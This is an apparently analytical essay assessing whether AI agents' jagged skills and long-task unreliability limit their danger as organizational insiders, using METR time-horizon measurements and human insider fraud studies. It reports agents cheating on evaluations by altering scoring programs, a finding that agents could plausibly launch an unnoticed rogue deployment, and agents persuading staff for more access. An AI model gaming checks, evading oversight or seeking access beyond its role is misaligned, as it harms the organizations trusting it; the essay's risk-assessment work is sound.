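# Uneven skills and unreliability on long tasks as a limit on AI insiders

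## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An AI insider is an AI agent that has legitimate access to an organization's systems and could use that access against the organization's interests. The idea comes from personnel security, which deals with risks from an organization's own staff. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer connected the field to AI in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a London defence and security institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition also works for AI if one replaces "person" with "entity".

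Companies and public bodies now give AI agents accounts, data and authority that once went only to employees. The risk depends partly on what an agent could do if it turned against the organization. Sceptics often argue that it could do less than a competent human insider, meaning an employee with ordinary professional skill and legitimate access, because its skills are uneven, its errors add up, and it loses track of what it is doing on long tasks. If they are right, safeguards designed for staff have some margin of safety when applied to agents. A better model could remove that margin, though, and the organization might not notice.

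### The parallel with trust in employees

Employers cannot inspect an employee's motives, yet they hire strangers and give them passwords within a week. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects another party to behave well. They also concede that security practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs that an employee is turning against their employer.

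Vetting, audits and the law explain part of this, and the limits on what one person can do explain another part. A payroll clerk who decides to steal from the firm knows payroll but probably not how to alter the access logs. The clerk also has ordinary work to finish, needs sleep, and must remember which lie they told each colleague. Martin and Mercer list competence among the main characteristics on which insiders differ, and they treat it as determining a person's capacity for harm; access determines how much harm the person can do without first gaining more access. An employer can estimate competence and access fairly well but cannot observe motive, so limits on ability provide some of the protection that knowing a person's motive would.

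A similar argument applies to AI agents. Nobody can yet verify what an agent will pursue in every situation, but if it is less capable than a competent employee, controls that contain the employee should also contain the agent.

The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a person with limited skill also has limited hours and a single pair of hands, while an agent works faster and can run in many copies. Martin and Mercer add that large-scale access "goes with the territory", since organizations deploy AI systems to process more data than people can. Of these limits, skill is therefore almost the only one that constrains an agent. But skill is easier to test in an agent than in a person. Martin and Mercer suggest that an assessor with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day, whereas a sound judgment of a human's trustworthiness takes far longer.

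The alleged shortfall in skill has three parts. The first is jaggedness, which means that one system has both strong and weak skills, in a pattern unlike a person's. For example, an office agent might summarize a forty-page lease accurately in a minute and then book the signing for a public holiday. Few clerks who could write the summary would make that mistake, so we can't infer an agent's skill at one task from its skill at another as we usually would with a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the same pattern inside the company, where agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

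Error compounding means that the chance of finishing a job falls as the number of steps that can spoil it grows. For example, an agent arranging a business trip may overlook that the flight lands the next morning, and then book the hotel, the car and the first meeting for the wrong date. People make such mistakes too, but they often catch them when the hotel confirmation arrives. The argument therefore depends more on how often agents notice and repair an error before it spreads than on how often they make one.

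Coherence means working from the same goal, facts and plan throughout a long job. Suppose a manager asks an agent to organize an office move and mentions in the first week that the budget excludes new furniture. In the third week, the agent orders desks. The agent carried out each step competently but lost track of a fact that the whole job depended on.

### Model, agent, harness and time horizon

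A model is a trained neural network that takes in text or other data and produces more of it. On its own it answers questions. An agent is a model that can also act, by running commands, opening files, sending messages and reading the results before it chooses the next step. The software that makes this possible, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model tools, memory, retries and checks. Test results depend on both the model and the harness, so an assessor who knows only which model an agent uses does not yet know what the agent can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries out a model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable harness before it measures anything, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

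METR measures the length of a task in human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's time horizon as the human time of tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times contracted professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, on most of its tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a few very slow ones than an ordinary average would. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

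A note by METR (2026) describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at much faster than people do. Performance can also be jagged among tasks of nearly the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon estimates are also imprecise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the same METR note gives a central figure of four hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

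METR also explains what counts as a long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system counts as long because each repair exposes new faults that only someone who remembers what has already failed can understand. An insider's scheme that has to adapt to what colleagues notice is much more like debugging.

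The professionals whose completion times METR uses to measure task length start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Real insiders are dangerous partly because they know the organization and its security arrangements. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a working day, although an agent with months of internal documents in its memory may not be much like a newcomer either.

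### Three versions of the claim

People who say that agents fall short of human insiders may mean any of three things:

- Agents are below a competent human insider today.
- They will stay below for a stated number of years.
- Something in how developers build them will keep them below for good.

The permanent version of the claim implies the other two, but they don't imply it. Proof that agents have already reached the human standard would disprove all three. Failures in this year's agents are evidence about agents this year, but they only weakly support a claim about 2030.

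To refute the claim about today, someone would have to show an agent completing a whole job that a competent insider could do, at a similar success rate and without human help at the hard points. A high average score would not be enough, because it may hide weakness in a skill the job requires. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 still favour the sceptics, with its agents completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. But an agent can fall short of the human standard and still do harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment found it plausible that agents at these companies were both able and motivated to launch a minimal rogue deployment, in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without any person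 knowing. The finding is only that this was plausible, and starting a minimal deployment may take much less than a competent employee can do.

The claim about the coming years can be refuted only if it includes a date. An agent that meets the standard before that date would refute it, and a horizon growing fast enough to get there early would be strong evidence against it. The evidence on horizon growth is better than its wide error bars suggest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is about 1.2 doublings, so if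 horizons double every four months, an error of that size would move the forecast date by only about five months. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

A single sound counterexample would refute the permanent version of the claim, provided its defenders have said in advance what they mean by "how agents are built". Suppose a model cannot keep track of a plan for a month, but a harness solves the problem by storing the plan in a file and checking each step against it. The model may still have the flaw, as a defender could reply, but the organization has given its passwords to the whole agent, including the harness. For this subject, the permanent version therefore has to be a claim about whole agents, which is much harder to defend than a claim about bare models.

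### Who argues what

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the current approach to AI, makes the reliability objection. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart with a 50% horizon of about sixteen hours, and alarm spread online. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar, that METR's 80% curve has the same shape but sits much lower, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He noted that the tasks cover only software and last a day or two at most, while engineers oversee projects for months or years. He credited much of the recent gain to code interpreters, verification and harnesses more than to larger models, and he doubted that these aids would work as well where results can't be formally checked. He called extrapolating the trend the "trillion pound baby fallacy", since a baby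 that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling it until college.

Marcus is right about the level, but the implications for the date support him less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reproduces METR's 80% chart, which puts Mythos Preview at about four hours. Going from four hours to sixteen takes two doublings, or eight months at a doubling time of four months. The gap at 99% could be far larger. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. METR expects the 99% trend to resemble the trends at 50% and 80% but has not measured it.

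Marcus has in mind an employer who needs every job to come out right, but a saboteur or thief needs to succeed only once. A 50% success rate, though poor for a product, is therefore alarming in a threat unless the first failed attempt exposes them.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that errors compound. A model that produces its output piece by piece can go wrong at every piece, so long outputs tend to drift off course. His view comes closest to the claim that the limit is permanent, since he attributes the problem to the models' design. Naam argues that agents doing real work inside OpenAI and Google manage far shorter tasks than the benchmark horizons imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, the limit will last longer than METR's chart suggests, though he does not claim it is permanent.

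Others expect the limit to disappear soon. According to Naam, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario of fast progress in 2025 in which agents would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how the group's director Daniel Kokotajlo, the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra have since given still more urgent warnings. They were responding to a METR report of November 2026, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of the models themselves. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small speed-up. Some who share the alarm do not endorse the shortest timelines. In *Quickly, There's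 No Time*, the commentator Zvi sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but puts the chance that AI will fully automate its own research by then at under 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates a long way.

Much of this dispute is about whether success on tasks that a computer can mark carries over to tasks that need judgment. METR added more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. An insider's job draws on both kinds of skill. An agent can check at once whether a stolen password works, but it has to judge whether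 a colleague has become suspicious, and it may learn the answer too late.

### The order of the assessment

An assessor first defines what a competent insider can do, on which jobs and over how long, because "below a competent insider" means little without that baseline. The assessor then measures the agent in the harness it will actually use. Insider jobs can run far longer than any test task, so the assessor has to estimate the agent's chance of finishing them from its results on shorter tasks. That estimate cannot show whether the agent keeps to its plan over days and weeks, so the assessor has to check this separately.

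The assessor then makes two corrections to the estimate. The first accounts for the demands of real work and usually lowers the estimate, because many jobs contain a binding skill, meaning an essential skill that the agent is weak at and that therefore determines its success on the job. The second raises the estimate to account for retries, automatic checks and the use of many copies of the agent. The assessor compares the corrected estimate with recorded incidents and full-length exercises, and returns to the earlier steps if they disagree. The assessor projects a date last, because an error in the starting level or doubling time would make the date wrong too.

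## Describing the human insider used as the standard

To compare an AI agent with a competent human insider, an assessor has to decide which job the insider does, what access and knowledge they start with, and what counts as success. Writers on personnel security often have a very capable person in mind. Martin and Mercer's archetype is a spy who works inside a sensitive government organization and secretly serves a foreign intelligence agency for years. Few employees or current AI agents would meet that standard.

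### What ordinary insiders do

Criminal cases show a more ordinary kind of insider. In *Insider Threat Study*, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) analysed 80 frauds against US organizations, mostly in banking and finance. Insiders committed 67 of them and outsiders committed 13. The researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and started from US Secret Service case files.

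Most of the offenders needed little technical skill. In 57 of the 80 cases, they used access their employer had granted or got around a procedure by non-technical means, such as altering bank statements and delivering them to customers by hand. Only six offenders had technical jobs, three at help desks and three as programmers, and four of those six used the privileges that came with the job. One programmer got into a co-worker's account because the password was easy to guess.

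These insiders did need to know how the organization handled money, and they needed a believable explanation when someone asked. A vice president at a federal credit union charged personal expenses to his corporate card, made fake invoices to justify cash advances, and claimed that restaurant bills were for meals with his employees. He also paid his wife's organization for fake services under a fake contract. A current language model could write any one of those invoices, but it is harder to make each new lie fit the earlier ones, and sceptics doubt an agent can do that.

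In the 47 insider cases with usable dates, employees had worked at the organization for an average of over five years before beginning the fraud, which then went undetected for an average of almost 32 months. Among staff below management level, accountants evaded detection longest, at 41 months. Audits exposed 41% of the frauds, and customer complaints or co-workers' suspicions exposed most of the rest. Software was known to have helped detect only 6%. A competent insider in these cases could therefore avoid raising the suspicions of auditors and co-workers for two or three years.

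This sample is biased because nearly all the insiders in it were convicted. As Martin and Mercer note in their RUSI commentary, the best insiders may never be found. The sample also leaves out insiders whose employers noticed in the first week and quietly dismissed them. Cummings and colleagues warn against generalizing from it, and organizations may now detect fraud faster than they did before 2012.

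Still, the cases are enough to define a usable standard. The insider is an employee in an ordinary role who works alone, with the access that role needs and a few years' knowledge of the organization. Assuming the insider works alone is fair because only 16% of the frauds involved collusion, and only one involved another insider. An organization worried about espionage needs a higher standard, because a capable intelligence agency can supply skills the insider lacks.

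### A short act and a long scheme

Two cases show how widely insider jobs differ. The short one is the opening example in the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's 2004 *Insider Threat Study*, which the 2012 research updates. CU Times' *Greed most common reason for insider crimes in financial services* (2004) retells how two credit union employees who had permission to update credit reports began changing them for money in the autumn of 1996. The changes required no skill beyond what the employees used every day.

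The long case comes from Cummings and colleagues. An accountant did such good work that her firm gave her sole responsibility for the accounts of two clients, one of them a staffing agency that her supervisor owned. She added a fake employee to the agency's payroll and paid herself through it for six years. She also wrote fraudulent cheques several times and deposited them in her own accounts. Her supervisor was preparing to buy a house when she noticed that a large amount of cash was missing. The accountant confessed when the supervisor confronted her.

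An assessor has to estimate the hours of active work from the tasks involved. For the payroll fraud, suppose the agency paid its staff every two weeks, which makes about 156 pay runs in six years. Five minutes on each comes to 13 hours. Setting up the fake employee and writing the cheques might take ten more hours, and keeping the books looking normal could take ten minutes to an hour a month. The total is about 35 to 95 hours.

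| | Changing one credit report | Payroll fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to update credit reports | Sole responsibility for the client's accounts |
| Component tasks | Agree a price; open the record; change the entry; collect the money | Create a fake employee; direct the pay to oneself; keep the employee in every pay run; write and deposit false cheques; keep the books looking normal |
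| Active human time (estimated) | Minutes for the change, an hour or two in all | 35 to 95 hours |
| Elapsed time | Hours or days (estimated) | Six years |
| Loss | Over $215,000 for the whole series of changes | Over $100,000 |

### Why active hours and elapsed time must stay apart

METR's time horizon is based on the time people spend actively working on a task. It doesn't count time when a scheme is running but nobody is working on it, such as a weekend when a fake employee remains on the payroll. An assessor who compares a time horizon with the total elapsed time of a scheme will therefore greatly overestimate how safe the organization is.

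The payroll fraud lasted six years, or about 12,000 working hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, would need its horizon to double nine or ten times to match that. If horizons double every four months, this would take a little over three years. Reaching 35 to 95 hours would take only one to three doublings, or about five to ten months.

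Even the 95 active hours make the fraud look harder than it was, because the accountant never had to spend them on one difficult problem. She repeated a small job every two weeks. In other long frauds, too, insiders stole occasionally and spent most of their time doing their ordinary jobs. Cummings and colleagues excluded one insider who stole 756 times in 47 months and found that the other schemes lasting 32 months or more averaged 58 thefts, which is fewer than two a month.

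Elapsed time also matters, because over six years the accountant had to remember what she had told her supervisor and keep the fake employee's details consistent, and every pay run gave someone a chance to notice. An agent could handle each pay run perfectly and still reveal the scheme in the second year by forgetting why the fake employee was on the payroll. The time horizon does not measure that risk, so an assessor should record elapsed time as well as working time.

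The active hours need another adjustment, because the accountant knew the payroll and METR's paid professionals start each task without context. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured the difference on a small set of problems in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held in a payroll office, a job that takes the resident accountant one hour would count as 5 to 18 hours when compared with an agent's time horizon. The ratio is probably smaller there, since payroll procedures vary less between firms than code does, but the adjustment still supports the sceptics' case. It is easy to forget because employers tend to judge a job's length by how long their own staff take.

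### How often skilled people fail

People are unreliable too, and a fair standard has to include their failures. METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at its shortest tasks, which are single decisions that take a few seconds. On the longer tasks, which take from a minute to around 30 hours, paid professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. Kwa and colleagues give a total of about 460 attempts for the main set of longer tasks, which would put the success rate at 62%. Most of these professionals had attended one of the world's top hundred universities, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. These figures seem to weaken Marcus's complaint that success half the time is a low bar.

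METR's tests do make people look less reliable than they would be in a job, though. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, participants could drop a task when they were making no progress, and they had an incentive to do so. METR also stopped most attempts at about eight hours. An employee who is stuck at the end of the day can ask a colleague for help or try again in the morning.

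METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four. Their geometric mean is two hours. A third person works for eight hours and gives up. If those eight hours count as the least that person would have needed, the mean rises to at least about 3.2 hours. An agent that completes the task has therefore completed a longer task than METR's figure suggests.

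ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that accounting for failed attempts raises agents' horizons by 28–47%. A four-hour horizon would become roughly five to six hours. At a doubling time of four months, this brings any forecast date forward by six to ten weeks, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The assessor also has to measure the insider's job the same way as the horizon. If the estimate for a fraud comes only from employees who managed it, the matching horizon is METR's original one, and using the higher figure would exaggerate what the agent can do.

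Some errors run in the other direction. METR estimated the human completion time for 21 of the 97 tasks in the main set because it had no usable successful human attempt. The task contributor says that the main evidence for their own task was the hours reported by a tester they had recruited, and that both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says that both were honest, but such an arrangement could easily make tasks look longer than they are and agents look better.

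Instead of choosing a fixed success rate, one can find the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, does this by fitting one curve to the success of METR's human participants and another to the success of each model, and finding where they cross. By this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post roughly estimates that models will reach human-level horizons in 2026 or 2027.

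The faster growth follows partly from the geometry. Let h be the task length at which success falls to 50%, and b the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer, with subscript A for the agent and H for people. For curves of the kind METR fits, the length t at which the agent and people are equally reliable is given by

log t = (b_A log h_A − b_H log h_H) / (b_A − b_H).

If the steepnesses stay fixed, a 1% rise in the agent's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by about b_A / (b_A − b_H) percent. The two doubling times differ by a factor of 3.6, which would make the human curve about 72% as steep as the agent's. When the steepnesses are nearly equal, a tiny improvement in the agent moves the crossing point a long way. The result also depends on human success rates for long tasks, which METR's time limit and the freedom to drop tasks push down. The question is the right one for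 an insider comparison, but these data are too weak to support a date.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin rejects the comparison more broadly. He calls METR's human participants an exceedingly small and biased sample of its researchers' peers and concludes that the results reveal almost nothing of substance. He is right that they don't represent office staff, and nobody has timed a few hundred payroll clerks on payroll tasks. But the bias probably understates the agents' ability. Strong professionals finish quickly, so METR's task lengths, and therefore the agents' time horizons, are shorter than they would be if ordinary employees had done the tasks. The small sample size is a better reason for caution.

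### What employees and agents each have

The standard employee's greatest advantage is knowledge that nobody has written down. After five years, an accountant knows which manager signs without reading and which client checks every line. An agent can read the written procedures in minutes, but may not learn these habits from them. Employees also tend to accumulate access, because organizations often fail to cancel old permissions when someone changes jobs.

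Relationships also help human insiders. The payroll accountant got sole control of the accounts because her employer valued her work, and her supervisor had little reason to check. In another of the 2012 cases, a programmer who had just lost her job persuaded someone to reactivate her remote access and then sabotaged the organization. Agents can try to persuade people too, and Martin and Mercer suggest that one might get more access by telling a systems manager that it could not do its work otherwise, but it would lack the years of personal contact that lead colleagues to stop asking questions.

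Human insiders also have bodies, and they can remember last year's work unaided. An AI agent can't hand a customer an altered paper statement, although fewer customers now expect paper ones. Its memory of earlier work depends on what its harness has stored.

AI agents work faster than human insiders, know more subjects, and don't get tired during long tasks. Martin and Mercer add that a model's training data probably includes every known insider case, and they expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones. They base this prediction on what models can do, because there were few recorded cases to test it against. One reason to doubt it is that an organization can record every command an agent issues, but not every private conversation between employees.

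### Which harms the limit prevents

An agent that loses track of its plan after a few days would probably do badly at embezzlement and worse at spying, but some of the most damaging insider acts don't require such persistence. In March 2002, a logic bomb (hidden code set to run at a chosen time or event) deleted 10 billion files at an international financial company. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center report that it hit over 1,300 servers and cost about $3 million to repair, roughly thirty times what the payroll accountant took in six years. Planting it required technical skill, but nobody had to keep up a false story for years afterward.

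Even among frauds, staying hidden longer added only modestly to the damage. In the 2012 study, schemes that lasted 32 months or more cost $479,000 on average, about a quarter more than the $382,750 average for shorter ones. Many of the shorter schemes still ran for months, so the figures are little help in estimating what someone could take in an afternoon.

Short harmful acts take little skill. Any employee with permission to edit credit reports could falsify one, but most never do, partly out of honesty and partly because they could lose their job or go to prison. The offenders in the 2012 study received 2.3 years in jail on average. Martin and Mercer note that nobody yet knows whether an AI system can be meaningfully held accountable. If an agent has the same editing rights and no comparable reason to hold back, its weakness on long tasks will not prevent a false entry that takes a minute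 to make. The assessor should therefore start from the agent's permissions and work out the shortest harmful task each one allows.

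## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

Once the insider's jobs are expressed in hours of human time, the assessor needs a figure for the agent in the same unit. Most published time horizons come from METR, and few organizations could afford to repeat its work. An assessor who uses one of these figures should know how METR estimates it and how far off it could be.

### From tasks to a curve

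METR begins by choosing tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170 for the first version, published in March 2025. Sixty-six were single decisions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and security tasks that take a person between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. The last seven were research engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

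An agent can do all of these tasks by typing commands and editing text, and a program scores the results. Where a task allows partial credit, METR sets the score that counts as a success. It also confirmed that at least one person had completed each task.

Skilled people then do the tasks while being timed, typically with about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's public data in October. For 29% of the tasks in the current suite, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

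METR runs the agent several times on each task and records whether each run succeeded, along with how long the task takes a human. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can usually do the others. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that nine crossword tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

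METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time in minutes and p is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It equals 0 when the chance is 50% and about 1.39 when the chance is 80%. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is the amount the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for t gives the two horizons:

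h₅₀ = 2^(α/β) and h₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

Claude Opus 4.5 makes a convenient example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons on the first suite as four hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon is about 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41, and α comes to about 3.3. These two numbers give a predicted success rate for any task length:

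| Human time of the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On these figures, it finishes one in three tasks that take a person two working days, so an organization would be badly wrong to treat "a horizon of about five hours" as a ceiling. It also fails about one in eleven tasks that take a person five minutes.

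The logistic curve summarizes results without explaining them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical problems, found the horizons useful for ranking models but called the curve a convenient form that does not describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that many other curves also fit the data and produce the same exponential growth, so the choice of curve matters little for the trend. It matters more for longer jobs, because a horizon curve cannot show how an agent's risk of failing changes as it works through a task, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

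### Why the 80% horizon is the weaker figure

The 80% horizon is the natural measure for an assessor who wants to know what an agent does reliably, but METR reads it from the fitted curve rather than measuring it separately. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, α and β, which have to fit the agent's results on short, medium and long tasks. METR acknowledges that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Success on long tasks flattens the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

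Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was the highest METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. The Decoder concluded that the model is strong mainly on longer tasks. That may be true, but the fitting method could also produce this pattern in a model that had improved at every length.

METR has said that a more flexible curve would be better and that it began reporting 80% horizons as something of an afterthought. Another remedy is to give every agent the same slope, β. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version, which METR had tried in its own research, predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. But with a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so it adds no information about the individual agent.

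A forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, goes further and claims that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Even if that overstates the error, the 80% figure depends too much on the shape of the curve to serve as a guarantee of reliability.

When people said that Claude Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart, Marcus replied that this was true only at 50% success and that the existing tasks left plenty of room to measure success at 80% or 95%. The suite does contain many tasks of the relevant length, but to use them, METR would have to estimate the upper part of the curve from the shorter tasks alone.

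### From the first suite to the November update

In the first paper, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. They also found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

The tasks soon became too short to test the best agents. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and by the end of 2025 these agents were finishing many of them. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including more long ones. In this version, the upper limit of Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

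The new suite also changed the measured horizons of existing models. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours 17 minutes on the first suite, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at three hours. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It also warns against comparing the two suites' growth over the whole period, because it did not re-estimate the horizons of models from before 2023. People now usually quote a doubling time of about four months. The difference from the original seven comes partly from measuring a later period with different tasks.

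The intervals widened again with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting that discourages extreme curves. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. A 20% cut equals only about six weeks of progress at the current pace. METR also concluded that fitting choices like this one affect the results more as agents approach the limit of the task suite.

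According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart on this suite ends in May 2026 with Mythos Preview's sixteen hours.

METR's update of 20 November added longer tasks, often called TH2. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article published the same day, some of the new tasks should take people far longer than anything in the original suite. The article also said people had often misread the original chart because its measures were complicated. METR needed longer tasks because a suite that stops at around 30 hours cannot test directly for a job like the payroll fraud. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and METR already had trouble establishing how long people take on long tasks.

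### What spoils a reading

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can finish and some harder ones that it can't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit on its ability. As a result, he adds, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also declined to take the 12-hour figure literally, although she works at METR and thought the result showed that her own forecasts had been too cautious.

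Repeating the same tasks doesn't make the estimate of an agent's horizon much more precise. The two public data releases contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs, but an agent tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task. If METR's curve were right and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. A sixth run on a task that the agent has already failed five times therefore adds little, and precision depends mostly on how many different tasks have lengths near the horizon.

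Cheating can distort a horizon even more. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or by changing the program that scores its work. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. An evaluator would get a success rate of 30% by counting the cheating attempts as failures, 50% by leaving them out, and 70% by counting them as successes.

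METR had to decide how to count cheating when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. Depending on the method, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the current doubling time. The two higher figures are also far longer than the longest tasks in the suite, so they depend on extending the curve past the data.

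For ordinary work, the lowest figure is the sensible one, since an employer gains nothing from a falsified result. An assessor of AI insiders should use the honest horizon to judge how long a task the agent can complete, and look at the cheated attempts separately, because they show what the agent does when it can't finish a task honestly. An agent that alters a marking program has got around a check on its own work, which insiders also need to do, though fooling a script is probably easier than fooling an auditor.

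The third problem is that most of the human times for long tasks are estimates. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. If the estimates are twice as long as people would actually need, the measured horizon of an agent near that length is also about twice too long.

If estimates of how long tasks take people were wrong by the same proportion at every length, the doubling time would not change, because every point on a logarithmic chart would shift by the same amount. Estimates that are wrong only for long tasks do change it. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from two hours to sixteen in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the sixteen-hour tasks really take people eight hours, the horizon doubled only twice, and the doubling time is six months.

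Kwa and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems with estimated human times. The doubling time was even shorter than on their own tasks. They suggested that the estimates may have been too low for the easier problems, which would make early models look worse than they were and growth look faster.

ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time barely changes is reassuring here, but it applies only to the tasks in that reanalysis. Most successes on longer tasks with estimated times come from the newest agents, so errors in those estimates would most affect the recent end of the trend.

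### Witkin's objections

Witkin objects to the tasks as well as to the people METR timed. He cites METR's own published list of ways they differ from real work. Programs grade the tasks, other agents don't interfere, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, and no model in the first paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

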